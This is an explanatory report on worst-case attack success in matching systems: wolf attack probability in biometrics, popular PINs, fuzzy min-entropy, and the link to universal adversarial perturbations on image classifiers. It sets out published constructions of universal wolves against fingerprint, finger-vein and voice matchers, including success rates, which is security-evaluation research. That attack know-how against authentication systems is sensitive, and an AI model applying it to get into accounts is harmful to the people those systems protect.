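# Measuring the best single attack input: worst-case success metrics and universal adversarial examples

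## How does the success of the best single input differ from an average error rate?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. A matching system compares an input with a template, the stored record of an enrolled person, and accepts or rejects the input as a match. Fingerprint readers, face unlock and telephone voice checks are matching systems. Engineers usually judge both classifiers and matching systems by their average error rate, which is how often they make mistakes on ordinary inputs. But an attacker who can choose any input will look for the one that succeeds most often, and its success rate can be many times the average.

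Since 2007, biometric security has called the highest success rate of any single input the wolf attack probability. Machine learning has a parallel problem. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and a universal adversarial perturbation is one small alteration that causes mistakes on many different inputs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) presented such perturbations, nearly invisible to the eye, that make neural networks mislabel natural images with high probability. In both fields, one fixed object has to work on a whole population, of templates in biometrics and of images in machine learning. Maximum single-input success is a convenient general name for the highest average success that one attacker-chosen object reaches over a stated population.

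### A PIN example

A thief's chance of guessing a PIN depends on how he picks the guess, even when the accounts stay the same. Suppose that 10% of people use the same four-digit PIN and the other 90% are spread evenly over the remaining 9,999 codes. A thief who tries the popular PIN gets into 10% of accounts. A thief who tries his own PIN on a stranger's card can expect to succeed about 1.0% of the time, which is the chance that two random people share a PIN. They both have the popular PIN with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, and share one of the other codes with probability 0.90² / 9,999, or about 0.008%. A thief who picks one of the 10,000 codes at random succeeds 0.01% of the time.

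Real PINs look much like this. ABC News' *Almost one in 10 people use the same four-digit PIN* (2025) analysed 29 million codes and found 1234 at 9.0%, followed by 1111 at 1.6%, 0000 at 1.1%, 1342 at 0.6% and 1212 at 0.4%. The squared shares add up to roughly 0.9%, which is the chance that two random entries agree, so the best guess again succeeds about ten times as often as the average. The codes come from leaked passwords and probably include duplicates, so they are a rough guide to the PINs people use at cash machines.

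How much the most common choice stands out depends on the population. In the data from *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), a study of smartphone unlock codes, the most common four-digit PIN was only 1.7 times as frequent as the runner-up, while the most common six-digit PIN, 123456, was 21 times as frequent as the next. There are a hundred times as many possible six-digit PINs as four-digit ones, but the study concludes that the most popular six-digit PINs may be easier to guess than the most popular four-digit ones.

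### Templates, thresholds and the usual averages

Two scans of the same finger are close but not identical, so a biometric system can't require an exact match, as a PIN check does, and has to accept anything close enough. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) describes the usual arrangement. At enrolment, a sensor measures the user, and software extracts a set of features from the measurement and stores them as a template. Later, somebody presents a finger or a face and claims an identity. The system extracts features s from the new sample, computes their distance d(s, t) from the claimed person's template t, and accepts if the distance is below a threshold τ. This one-to-one check is called verification. In identification, the system compares the sample with every template in the database.

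The false rejection rate (FRR) is the average probability that the system rejects a genuine user. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the average probability that it accepts one person's sample as another person's. A looser threshold lowers the FRR and raises the FAR. To compare systems with a single figure, researchers often use the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the FAR and FRR are equal.

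As a measure of security, the false acceptance rate (FAR) covers only zero-effort attacks, in which an impostor presents his own finger. Inuma and colleagues call this assumption irrational, since a serious attacker will present something more likely to be accepted. The FAR is also averaged over both impostors and victims, so it can hide a much higher success rate for a particular impostor or against a particular victim.

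### Wolves among speakers

Speech researchers knew about those peaks long before there was a measure for them. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) used an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, to sort speakers into four types. Sheep are the ordinary majority. Goats are hard to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of false rejections. Lambs are easy to imitate, so a random stranger is unusually likely to pass as one. Wolves are unusually good at passing as others. False acceptances are more likely when the template belongs to a lamb or the input comes from a wolf.

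To find wolves, the team scored each speech segment against the voice models of all the other speakers, kept the highest score, and averaged these top scores for each speaker. If the speaker made no difference, about one in twenty speakers would have an average outside a band calculated in advance. The team took speakers above the band to be wolves, and a rank test on 219 women's voices rejected the hypothesis of no difference at the 0.01 level. The scores came from one system, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and from 399,462 trials in which the voice and model belonged to different people. The team used only female speakers, and only one type of microphone so that equipment differences would not affect the result.

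Doddington and colleagues expected a continuum of more and less wolf-like speakers rather than a separate group of wolves, and they allowed that the telephone a speaker used might explain part of the effect. Their tests establish that impostors differ in how often they are accepted, but don't give the rate for the most successful one. They mention an analysis of the previous year's data in which the false acceptance rate varied by a factor of nine between random selections of speakers, at a fixed rate of false rejections. An average that varies this much with the choice of speakers is a poor guide to how often one well-chosen speaker would be accepted. The wolves of 1998 were people, and the danger the team had in mind was that somebody might find and recruit them.

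### Une, Otsuka and Imai's definition

An attacker can give a matching algorithm numbers that no human body would produce. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007) based their measure in *Wolf Attack Probability* on this observation. A draft international standard of the time still defined a wolf as a biometric sample that resembles most templates. Une and colleagues extended this definition to every possible input, including synthetic data and artefacts presented to the sensor, because earlier experiments had shown that some systems accept artificial fingers.

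Let S be the set of all possible inputs and T the set of templates taken from all people. For an input s, write p(s) for the average, over all templates t in T, of the probability that the system accepts s against t. The definitions are then short:

- A wolf is an input that falsely matches multiple templates.
- A p-wolf is an input whose average acceptance p(s) equals p.
- A universal wolf is a 1-wolf, an input that matches every template.
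- The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the maximum of p(s) over all s in S.

Like the FAR, the WAP depends on the threshold, and a stricter threshold usually lowers it. Une and colleagues constructed a universal wolf for a published finger-vein matching algorithm.

The definition assumes that the attacker has complete information about the matching algorithm but none about the biometric sample of the person he wants to impersonate. The first assumption is the usual caution of security engineering, since an attacker who knows less can only do worse. The second means that WAP is an upper bound on the success of a single attempt only when the attacker has no information about the victim's sample. An attacker who lifts the victim's fingerprint from a glass or downloads a photograph of the victim's face can easily exceed it.

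The second assumption also explains why the maximum is taken outside the average. If the order were reversed, the attacker could choose the best input separately for each template, like the thief in the PIN example who has watched every victim type. Nearly every template matches some input, if only the owner's own finger, so the result would be close to 100% for any system that works at all. WAP is useful for comparing systems only because the attacker must choose one input before he learns anything about whom he faces.

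Because WAP averages over templates, it is also insensitive to lambs, which are templates that accept almost anybody. In a population of n people, one carelessly enrolled lamb adds at most 1/n to the WAP, though its owner may reasonably care a great deal about the weakness.

Later authors disagree about what makes an input a wolf, though the definition doesn't change the maximum success rate. Une and colleagues require only two matches, so in a large population with a loose threshold nearly everybody qualifies. Inuma and colleagues require an acceptance rate above the population's average. *Biometric Masterkeys* (2021) uses the false match rate, a near-synonym of the FAR, as the cutoff. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) still allows a wolf to be any of a wide range of inputs, but adds a narrower term, the master biometric attack, for a wolf that looks like a real face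 or fingerprint. The distinction matters wherever a guard or a liveness check would notice a strange object at the sensor.

### The average never exceeds the maximum

Une and colleagues state that FAR ≤ WAP and call the proof trivial. In their notation, the FAR is the average of p(s) over inputs from human beings. An average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, so the FAR is at most the highest p(s) among human inputs. Because human inputs are a subset of all inputs, that value is at most the highest p(s) among all inputs, which is the WAP.

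FAR and WAP can differ for two reasons, which correspond to the two steps. Some people may be much better impostors than others, the possibility investigated in the speaker study, or some artificial input may succeed more often than any human sample. The two rates are equal only if all human samples do equally well and no artificial input does better. For example, if ten PINs were each used by 10% of users, two random people would have the same PIN 10% of the time, and no guess could succeed more often than that.

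### Several tries

Most systems allow more than one attempt. An attacker who tries k inputs against one randomly chosen template succeeds if at least one of them matches. The probability of this is at most the sum of the k separate match probabilities, each of which is at most WAP, so k tries succeed with probability at most k × WAP.

The bound also covers an attacker who chooses each guess based on the earlier ones, provided that the system answers only "accept" or "reject". Until the attacker gets in, every response is a rejection, so the guesses could have been listed beforehand. The bound fails if the system reveals how close each attempt came, because a similarity score carries information about the victim's template. This breaks the second assumption and lets the attacker improve the input step by step.

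If an account locks after five attempts and the total risk should stay below one in a thousand, the bound shows that a WAP of at most 0.02% is enough, though this may be stricter than necessary. For the leaked PINs, the bound for five tries is 5 × 9.0%, or 45%, but the five most popular codes together open only 12.7% of accounts. The bound is loose because the second guess is so much weaker than the first. The two invented populations both have a WAP of 10%, but five tries open 50% of accounts in the one with ten equally common PINs, where the bound is exact, and barely more than 10% in the other. A security assessment of a system that permits several attempts should therefore give the combined success rate of the best k inputs as well as the rate for the best single input. *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* does so for PINs, with a success rate for an attacker who has a limited number of guesses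 per account.

Une and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least 1/WAP inputs to be sure of getting in, whoever the victim is. Each input matches a share of at most WAP of the templates in T, so l inputs together match a share of at most l × WAP, even if no two of them match the same template. If they match every template, l × WAP must be at least 1, so l ≥ 1/WAP. Equality holds only when the inputs divide the templates into equal portions without overlap.

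In the original PIN example, the theorem gives a lower bound of 10 guesses, but the true number is 10,000 because every code has some users. The gap is nearly as large for the leaked PINs, where the lower bound is 12 guesses but the 50 most popular codes cover only a little over a fifth of the entries. A low WAP therefore rules out a short list of inputs that together cover every case, but a high WAP doesn't imply that such a list exists unless it equals 1, in which case a single input is enough.

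Identification also raises the risk because the system compares one input with many templates, so a match rate that seems low for a door with one owner can be too high for a door that opens to anyone on a list. If 100 people enrol independently and an input matches 1% of the population, the chance that it matches at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Random claims and false claims

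The proof that FAR ≤ WAP did not address one complication. If FAR counts only attempts under somebody else's name, it averages over a slightly different set than WAP, which includes all templates. Inuma and colleagues therefore define two probabilities for each sample w. FAR_w is the probability that the system accepts w under a false claim, meaning an identity other than w's own. AR_w is the probability that it accepts w under a random claim, where the identity may be any of the n users. WAP is the maximum of AR_w.

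An artificial sample belongs to nobody, so every claim made with it is false and the two rates are equal. A human sample has one chance in n of landing on its owner's template, where the system accepts it with probability 1 − FRR_w. This gives

AR_w = (1/n)(1 − FRR_w) + (1 − 1/n) FAR_w.

Whether the difference matters depends on the number of users. If a person has a false acceptance rate of 0.1% and a false rejection rate of 2%, her acceptance rate under a random claim is 0.100% among a million users. Among a thousand users it is 0.198%, nearly double, and about half of that comes from her own template. A WAP estimate from a small test set of real people will therefore overstate the danger unless it excludes each person's own template or corrects for it.

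The correction also shows when WAP is at least FAR. Averaging AR_w over all users gives AR, which is a weighted average of 1 − FRR, with weight 1/n, and FAR, with the remaining weight. WAP is always at least AR, and AR is at least FAR as long as FAR ≤ 1 − FRR, meaning that the system accepts rightful owners at least as readily as strangers. Any usable system meets this condition, but the inequality can fail without it. For example, if a system has two users and its matcher always rejects the owner and always accepts the other person, its FAR is 100%. Each user's sample succeeds on only half of random claims, so the WAP is 50% if no artificial input does better.

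The companion paper *A new framework for constructing matching algorithms secure against the wolf attack* (2009), by the same three authors, gives a version that holds without the condition: FAR ≤ n/(n − 1) × WAP. The factor n/(n − 1) is 2 with two users, as in the absurd example, and about 1.001 with a thousand. The paper also states that the attacker picks the identity uniformly at random, so AR_w can be read as his chance of success. The model does not cover an attacker who can pick out the lambs among the users.

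The same paper connects WAP to the equal error rate (EER). If no input, human or artificial, had a success rate above AR, all the measures would be nearly equal in a large population at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal, and the EER would accurately measure the risk from a single deliberate attempt. Any gap between the WAP at that threshold and the EER is due to inputs that succeed more often than average, and the size of that gap can't be determined from the EER alone.

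### The same maximum as an entropy

Cryptographers also arrived at this quantity while trying to turn biometric readings into secret keys, which is difficult because keys must be exact and readings are noisy. A fuzzy extractor solves this with two procedures. The first takes an initial reading and produces a key and a public helper string. The second takes the helper string and a later reading, and reproduces the key if the later reading is within a distance r of the first. Since the helper string is public, an attacker can run the second procedure on any guessed reading and obtain the key if the guess is within r of the initial reading.

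Fuller, Reyzin and Smith, in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, a 2020 journal article that grew out of a 2016 conference paper, measure how hard such a guess is. Let W be the distribution of readings across the population, and let B(s) be the ball of radius r around a point s, containing every point at distance r or less. The attacker's best guess is the centre of the ball into which W falls most often. They define the fuzzy min-entropy as

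H = −log₂ ( max over s of Pr[W lies in B(s)] ).

Now take a matching system that accepts s whenever its distance from the template is at most r, and let the templates follow the distribution W. The average acceptance p(s) is the share of templates within distance r of s, and this share is Pr[W lies in B(s)]. The maximum over s is therefore the WAP, and

H = −log₂ WAP, or equivalently WAP = 2^(−H).

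The equality requires that the attacker can submit any point in the feature space. If he must use a camera or fingerprint sensor, some points may be out of reach, and noise may alter the one he aims for. His best success is then at most 2^(−H), so the entropy gives a conservative estimate of security. The acceptance rule of Inuma and colleagues requires a distance "below the threshold", while the ball includes distances of "at most r". In a finite space this makes no difference, because one can set r to the largest distance that still passes.

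When the radius is zero, the ball is a single point, so fuzzy min-entropy becomes ordinary min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the most common value's probability. PIN researchers use this measure. A uniformly random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of min-entropy. In the example with one popular code, the 1.0% chance that two people have the same code corresponds to 6.6 bits, but the min-entropy is 3.3 bits.

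The maximum, measured in bits, also limits the length of the cryptographic key that a biometric can produce. Fuller and colleagues prove that, with suitably small error allowances, the key can be at most 2 bits longer than the fuzzy min-entropy. The attacker's best guess reproduces the key about as often as the true reading falls within the heaviest ball, so a key longer than this limit would be easier to guess than a truly random key of the same length. A system with a WAP of one in a million, about 20 bits, therefore supports a key of at most 22 bits, while ordinary cryptographic keys have 128 or more.

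The fuzzy min-entropy is hard to compute, and the usual substitute can be too pessimistic to be useful. It subtracts the logarithm of the number of points in a ball from the ordinary min-entropy, as though every point in the heaviest ball were as likely as the likeliest reading. Fuller and colleagues apply this to iris codes, which are strings of 2,048 bits. Comparisons by the computer scientist John Daugman suggest that iris codes have about 249 bits of entropy, but a ball of radius 205 contains so many strings that the result is far below zero. The corresponding upper bound on WAP is therefore greater than 1.

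Observed irises, however, lie far apart. The closest two from different eyes differed in 548 bits. If a match allows at most 205 differing bits, two irises that match the same string can differ in at most 410, so no string, natural or artificial, could match two irises in the sample. Among N such irises, the highest success rate for a single string would be 1/N. The argument fails once the tolerance reaches 274 bits, half of 548, and Daugman's recommended tolerance is somewhere above 205. The argument also assumes that the system compares all 2,048 bits. As Inuma and colleagues describe it, Daugman's later algorithm ignores bits that eyelids or reflections obscure, so the number of bits compared varies between matches.

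Fuller and colleagues and Inuma and colleagues both warn that the success rate of the best input depends on a distribution nobody has seen in full. A designer sets thresholds from a model of how templates are distributed. Fuller's group points out that the attacker's model may be better, since he may have more resources and can keep working on it after the system is in use. When Inuma's group examines Daugman's algorithm, it also assumes that the attacker knows more precisely than the designer does how the distances from each input are distributed. He can then look for the input whose distances vary most, which the system will accept far more often than average.

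## What did the maximum reveal in matchers built without deep learning?

Before neural networks became standard in biometric matching, engineers wrote the comparison rules by hand and often published them as formulas. Researchers could therefore look for the best attack input with algebra instead of trial and error. They did so for fingerprints, finger veins and voices, and each time found an artificial input whose success rate was far above the system's average error rate.

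### Fingerprints with a minutia at every site

Many fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Each minutia has a location and a ridge direction. A simple matcher counts the minutiae in the input that match the template in both location and direction, and accepts the input if the count reaches a required number m.

Une and colleagues studied such a matcher using the parameters from an earlier security analysis by Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001). The image is 300 by 300 pixels and each minutia takes up a 15 by 15 square, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible sites. The matcher distinguishes four directions. A template has 40 minutiae, and in the main example the matcher requires 25 matches.

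Ratha's team had estimated the chance that a brute-force attacker would succeed by submitting 40 random minutiae, the same number as in the template. Une and colleagues report this estimate as about 2⁻⁸⁰, although the approximate formula they print gives about 2⁻⁹⁵ for these values. Their own exact calculation gives 2⁻¹¹¹, so both figures overstate the attacker's chance of success with this kind of input.

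The exact calculation first finds the probability of each possible number of template minutiae falling on sites that the input also occupies. At least 25 of those minutiae must then agree with the input in direction, each with probability 1/4. An input with 40 minutiae occupies a tenth of the sites, so on average only four of the template's 40 minutiae fall on them. The chance that exactly 25 do is about 2⁻⁶², and the chance that all 25 then agree in direction is 2⁻⁵⁰. Adding the cases with more than 25 shared sites brings the total probability of a match to about 2⁻¹¹¹.

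An attacker can skip the first stage by putting a minutia at every one of the 400 sites. Each template minutia then has a counterpart in the right place, wherever it is, and only the directions are left to chance. The attacker has 40 chances of 1/4 each and needs at least 25 successes. This is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

WAP = Σ (from t = 25 to 40) C(40, t) × (1/4)ᵗ × (3/4)⁴⁰⁻ᵗ ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2⁻²¹.

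That is about one in 1.7 million, which is 2⁵⁹ times the earlier estimate and 2⁹⁰ times the exact figure for 40-minutiae inputs. Of that 2⁹⁰, a factor of roughly 2⁶¹ comes from no longer having to guess the sites. The remaining factor of 2²⁹ arises because getting 25 directions right out of 40 is much easier than getting 25 right out of 25.

The rate rises steeply from one in 1.7 million if the matcher requires fewer matches. The same formula gives 5.4% for 15 required matches and 56% for 10.

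The calculation assumes that all four directions are equally likely at every site and independent of each other. Under those assumptions, it doesn't matter which directions the attacker chooses. But the ridges of real fingers follow a few common patterns, so an attacker can partly predict the direction at a given site. Suppose the most common direction at each site had a probability of 40% instead of 25%, and the directions were still independent. An input with the most common direction everywhere would then get 25 matches about 0.34% of the time. For real fingerprints, 2⁻²¹ is therefore probably too low.

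The model also allows only one minutia per site. If a matcher accepted four minutiae at the same site, one for each direction, an input with 1,600 of them would match every template.

Ratha's team had foreseen inputs with far too many minutiae and said that a system could easily detect and reject them. Une and colleagues reply that one should first evaluate the matching algorithm without additional safeguards. Refusing inputs with more than 80 minutiae, twice the number in a template, would cut the success rate for random placement to about 2⁻⁷⁹ by the exact formula, though an attacker who concentrated on the sites where minutiae are most common would do better. A WAP figure is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of which inputs the system will consider.

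### A vein pattern with no definite pixels

Finger-vein readers shine infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin absorbs the light, so the veins show up as dark lines. Miura, Nagasaka and Miyatake (2004), in *Feature extraction of finger-vein patterns based on repeated line tracking*, described a method developed at Hitachi for extracting and comparing these lines.

To save time, the method shrinks the extracted pattern to a third of its width and height, so each new pixel stands for a block of nine old ones. The new pixel counts as vein or background if nearly the whole block is one or the other, and as "ambiguous" if the block is mixed. Ambiguous pixels occur mostly along the edges of veins, where a slight shift of the finger could turn vein into background or the reverse. The matcher ignores them so that it won't reject genuine users over such small shifts.

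The matcher then computes a mismatch ratio:

R = (places where one pattern has vein and the other has background) / (vein pixels in the input + vein pixels in the template).

It tries a range of alignments and uses the one with the fewest mismatches. If R is no higher than the threshold, it accepts.

The method performed very well by the usual measure, the equal error rate (EER). Miura and colleagues tested it on two images of each of 678 fingers from people at their laboratory and reported an EER of 0.145% at a mismatch ratio of 37.6%. Patterns from different fingers typically had a mismatch ratio of around 50%. The paper cites EERs between 0.2% and 4% for fingerprint systems of the time.

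Now suppose that every pixel of the input is ambiguous. The numerator is 0 because the input has neither vein nor background, so no place can have vein in one pattern and background in the other. The denominator, the number of vein pixels in the template, is positive for any real finger. R is therefore 0 for every template, and the matcher accepts the input at any threshold. Watanabe, Shigetomi and colleagues (2006) published this result in *Universal Wolves in a Matching Algorithm for Finger Vein Patterns*, a year before the paper that defined WAP.

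The matching rule thus had a WAP of 100% and an EER of 0.145%. The Hitachi test included 459,006 comparisons between different fingers, but more of these comparisons wouldn't have revealed the problem, because real fingers don't produce such a pattern.

The formula treats the input and the template alike, so the weakness also applies to templates. Watanabe and colleagues note that if somebody managed to enrol an all-ambiguous pattern, the resulting template would match any input. It would be the most extreme lamb possible, but it would hardly change the WAP.

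A system can easily reject an input that consists only of ambiguous pixels, but Watanabe and colleagues point out that a partly ambiguous input would pass this check and may also have a high success rate. A rough calculation suggests that making fewer than half of the input's pixels ambiguous can be enough. If two different fingers have equally many vein pixels and a mismatch ratio of 50%, making a random share a of the input's pixels ambiguous multiplies the numerator by 1 − a. Only the input's half of the denominator shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio becomes (1 − a)/(2 − a). At a = 40% this is 37.5%, just under the threshold in the Hitachi test. Watanabe and colleagues suggest computing the ratio of ambiguous pixels to vein pixels in each pattern and rejecting the input if the two ratios differ too much. They say the permitted difference should be set by experiment.

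### From the formula to a physical object

Watanabe and colleagues and Une and colleagues both stressed that they had found a universal wolf only for the matching algorithm. In a complete system, a camera takes a picture and software extracts the vein pattern, and these steps might never produce an all-ambiguous pattern. Une and colleagues had no universal wolf for the whole system.

A physical test followed in 2016, when Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues presented an artificial object to their own experimental vein reader (*Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*). They compared one image of the object with 280 images of 70 human fingers, four of each. At a threshold of 37, the object matched 51.6% of the images. The reader's EER at this threshold was 1.6%, which means it would have accepted an ordinary stranger's finger about 1.6% of the time. It accepted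 the object about 32 times as often.

The result comes from a single input, so apart from sampling error it is only a lower bound on the experimental system's WAP. A better object might have reached 70% or 100%. The test used only 70 fingers, so the figure could have been about ten percentage points higher or lower with another group of people.

The object fell short of the theoretical 100% because the camera and extraction software didn't produce the ideal pattern. Noise and uneven lighting made the software label some pixels as definite vein or definite background, and those pixels could disagree with a template. Otsuka and colleagues say an ideal sample is not easy to make in a real experiment. The object still had a one-in-two chance of success at the sensor, which is a very poor result for an authentication system.

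The test doesn't show that commercial vein readers had the same weakness. Ohki, Hidano and Takehisa (2012), in *Evaluation of wolf attack for classified target on speaker verification systems*, give two reasons why an attacker may not reach the theoretical WAP in practice. Outsiders usually can't see how the matching algorithm works, and a guard or a liveness check may reject an artificial sample. They therefore designed an attack on voice systems that doesn't depend on the matching algorithm and uses sounds that listeners can't identify as artificial. The attack became more efficient when they made one wolf for men and another for women. A later paper by Ohki and Otsuka reports that the 2012 experiment reached a 92% success rate within three tries.

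### Voices far from everybody's voice

In 1998, Doddington and colleagues looked for wolves who were human speakers that happened to resemble others, but the strongest known wolves in many later voice systems don't resemble anyone.

Such a system uses two statistical models, one of the claimed speaker's voice and one, called the background model, of speakers in general. It computes how probable a sample's features are under each model and divides the first probability by the second. If this likelihood ratio is above the threshold, the system accepts the claim.

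The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem in statistics, provides a strong argument for this rule. If both models are exactly right, no other rule has a lower false rejection rate (FRR) at the same false acceptance rate (FAR). Even so, Ohki and Otsuka (2014), in *Theoretical vulnerability in likelihood-ratio-based biometric verification*, achieved a WAP of 60% against a system of this type on real speech data. Their analysis relies on the unavoidable error in the background model, which only approximates the true distribution of features. The lemma also concerns averages over samples that people produce. Accepting an input that almost never occurs barely changes those averages, so a rule can be optimal on average and still respond absurdly to such inputs.

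In an earlier, simpler experiment, Kryszczuk and Drygajlo (2005) added random noise to images submitted to a face verification system that used likelihood ratios. The noisy images were extremely improbable under both models in the ratio, and once the noise exceeded 50%, the system accepted almost every identity claim.

In *Theoretical vulnerabilities in MAP speaker adaptation*, Ohki and Otsuka (2017) went further and proved that a common type of voice system must have very strong wolves. A few recordings of a new user are not enough to build a voice model from scratch, so the system starts from the background model and shifts it towards the recordings. This is called MAP (maximum a posteriori) adaptation. The widely used version called linear scoring moves only the model's centres and keeps their spread the same, which makes the computation much faster.

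The idea of the proof is visible with a single feature x. Let the background model be a bell curve with mean μ, and the speaker's model a bell curve with mean μᵤ and the same standard deviation σ. The squared terms cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log L(x) = ((μᵤ − μ)/σ²) × (x − (μ + μᵤ)/2).

This is a straight line in x, so the score has no peak near the speaker's own voice and rises without limit on one side. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and μᵤ = 0.1, a typical sample from the speaker, x = 0.1, scores only 0.005, while an input of x = 1,000 scores about 100. That input is extremely improbable under both models, but it is much more probable under the speaker's, and the score depends only on the ratio.

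If the speaker's mean is below the background mean, the line slopes the other way and x = −1,000 gets the high score. So when x is far enough from zero, every speaker's model accepts exactly one of x and −x.

Real systems use many features and describe voices with a mixture of many bell curves, called components. Ohki and Otsuka consider an input λv, which lies at a distance λ in some direction v. When λ is large, the component with the greatest spread in that direction dominates both models. Write μᵢ for the mean of this component in the background model, μᵢᵘ for its mean in the model of speaker u, and Σᵢ for its covariance matrix, which describes the spread. Then

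log L(λv) ≈ λ (μᵢᵘ − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ v,

apart from a term that becomes negligible in comparison. The expression is again linear in λ, and replacing v by −v reverses its sign. (The proof sets aside speakers whose shift has no effect in the direction v, a coincidence of negligible probability.) Given any threshold, one can choose λ so large that each enrolled speaker's model accepts exactly one of the two inputs. Their acceptance rates therefore satisfy

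p(x) + p(−x) = 1,

and at least one of them is 0.5 or higher.

The attacker doesn't know which of the two inputs a victim's model accepts, but he can try both, and every speaker's model accepts one of them. The probability of success in k tries is at most k × WAP, so a WAP of 0.5 allows at most 100% success in two tries. This pair reaches that limit because no speaker's model accepts both inputs. The WAP may be higher than 0.5. If most speakers' models are shifted to the same side in some direction, a single input on that side gets into most accounts.

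Ohki and Otsuka tested the theorem on Spear, an open-source toolkit for speaker recognition, with Japanese speech from 200 men and 200 women. They trained the background model on 200 speakers and divided the rest into two groups of 100 for tuning and evaluation. The EER was between 0.8% and 1.4%, depending on whether the models had 64, 128, 256 or 512 components. At those thresholds and at others, a sample consisting only of the large vector succeeded on the first try against 48% to 52% of speakers. When the attacker could follow it with the negative vector, the success rate was 98% or 99%. The attack probably failed against a few speakers because their models had moved so little in the chosen direction that fooling them would have required an even larger vector.

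Modelling each voice in more detail, with 512 components instead of 64, lowered the EER from 1.4% to 0.8%, but the attack succeeded about as often as before.

The attack also worked, though less well, when nearly the whole sample was real speech. The system splits speech into frames of about 10 milliseconds, and Ohki and Otsuka replaced one frame of a real recording with the large vector. This succeeded against 28% to 39% of speakers on the first try and 46% to 69% within two tries. The system pools the frame scores to score a recording, so one enormous frame score can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

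These experiments assume that the attacker can feed any numbers directly into the matcher. Ohki and Otsuka did not try to produce the vectors by playing sound into a microphone, and they leave open whether this is possible. Their results are therefore comparable to those for the all-ambiguous vein pattern before anyone had tested it on a physical reader.

The proof also suggests making the background model wider than the speakers' models, a possible countermeasure that Ohki and Otsuka mention but did not test. If the adaptation also changes the models' spread, the squared terms no longer cancel, and far from the centre they outweigh the other terms. With a wider background model, the ratio falls towards zero there and the system rejects extreme inputs. But a speaker's model that is wider than the background model in some direction will accept any sufficiently large input in that direction,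 positive or negative. If all the speakers' models are wider in the same direction, one input can match everybody.

### Comparison rules that are not distances

The papers treat these weaknesses separately, but they probably share a cause, which is that none of the three comparison rules is a true distance. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct path from A to C is never longer than the path through B. So if an input is within τ of two templates, those templates are within 2τ of each other. The earlier argument that no string could match two of the observed irises relied on this fact.

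The vein rule breaks the triangle inequality even at a single pixel. An ambiguous pixel is at distance 0 from both a vein pixel and a background pixel, but those two are at distance 1 from each other. An input made of ambiguous pixels can therefore be at distance 0 from every template, even when the templates are far apart. Removing the ambiguous pixels would fix most of the problem, but not all of it, because the rule also divides by the total number of vein pixels in the two patterns being compared. For example, take two patterns with one vein pixel each, in different places, and a third pattern with vein pixels in both places. The first two have a mismatch ratio of 1, but each has a ratio of only 1/3 with the third.

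The fingerprint matcher counts how many of the template's minutiae the input reproduces and ignores any extra ones. Two templates with no occupied site in common share no minutiae, but an input with all 80 of their minutiae matches both perfectly. If the matcher also counted extra minutiae as mismatches, it would compute a true distance, and the input with 400 minutiae would have at least 360 mismatches with every template.

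The likelihood ratio is even less like a distance, because moving away from a speaker's voice can improve the score without limit. If two speakers' models have means of 0.1 and 0.2 in the one-feature example, an input of 1,000 is about 1,000 away from both. A distance-based rule would reject it for both speakers, but the likelihood ratio gives it log scores of about 100 and 200.

But a true distance doesn't guarantee a low WAP. The rule "accept only the same PIN" uses a distance of 0 for equal codes and 1 for different ones, and a popular PIN still opens many accounts. With a looser threshold, the best input can even be one that nobody would choose. In a space with many dimensions, templates can all lie at distance 1 from a central point while most pairs are about 1.41 apart. At a threshold of 1.2, two strangers would almost never match, but an input at the centre would match everyone.

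## How is the maximum defined for a neural classifier, and what changes?

WAP is defined in terms of templates and acceptance, but the same calculation works equally well for a neural network that labels photographs, once it is clear what the attacker may choose and what varies between attempts.

### One formula and three attacks

Let A be the set of objects the attacker may choose from, and P the population that the chosen object will meet. Write success(a, x) for the probability that object a succeeds against member x. The maximum single-input success is

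M(A, P) = max over a in A of ( average over x in P of success(a, x) ).

| Attack | What the attacker chooses | Population | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | any input s | templates t | the system accepts s against t |
| Universal perturbation | a change v of size at most ε | images x with known true labels | the classifier gives x + v a wrong label |
| One input for many models | any input s | models trained for the same task | the model gives s a wrong label |

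In the first row, M is the WAP. In the second row, M is the worst-case universal error, the highest share of wrong labels that one shared perturbation within the size limit can cause. An example for the last row is an advert worded to get past as many different spam filters as possible.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, use definitions very similar to those of Une and colleagues. They write p(u) for the probability that adding u changes the label of a random image, and call u a universal perturbation "with threshold p(u)", much as Une's group calls an input a p-wolf. Their "worst-case UAP robustness" is the highest p(u) of any perturbation up to size ε. Despite the name, a higher value means a less robust classifier.

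*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) applies the same idea to a finite set of k images, and expresses it as the network's lowest possible accuracy when the same perturbation is added to every image. It also examines whether there is a counterpart of a universal wolf, meaning a single perturbation that makes the network mislabel all k images.

No published paper in English or Japanese appears to apply WAP by name to universal perturbations. This report draws the correspondence from the two definitions, which have the same form.

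*Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (Amada, Liew and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to connecting wolves with universal perturbations. Amada, Liew and colleagues changed the pixel values in a photograph of one person by at most 10 on the usual 0–255 scale, to make it match as many other people as possible. The population consists of people, as with a wolf, but the attacker may make only a small change, as with a universal perturbation. The paper cites work on both, but it reports the false match rate averaged over alterations of five or ten starting photographs, not the maximum.

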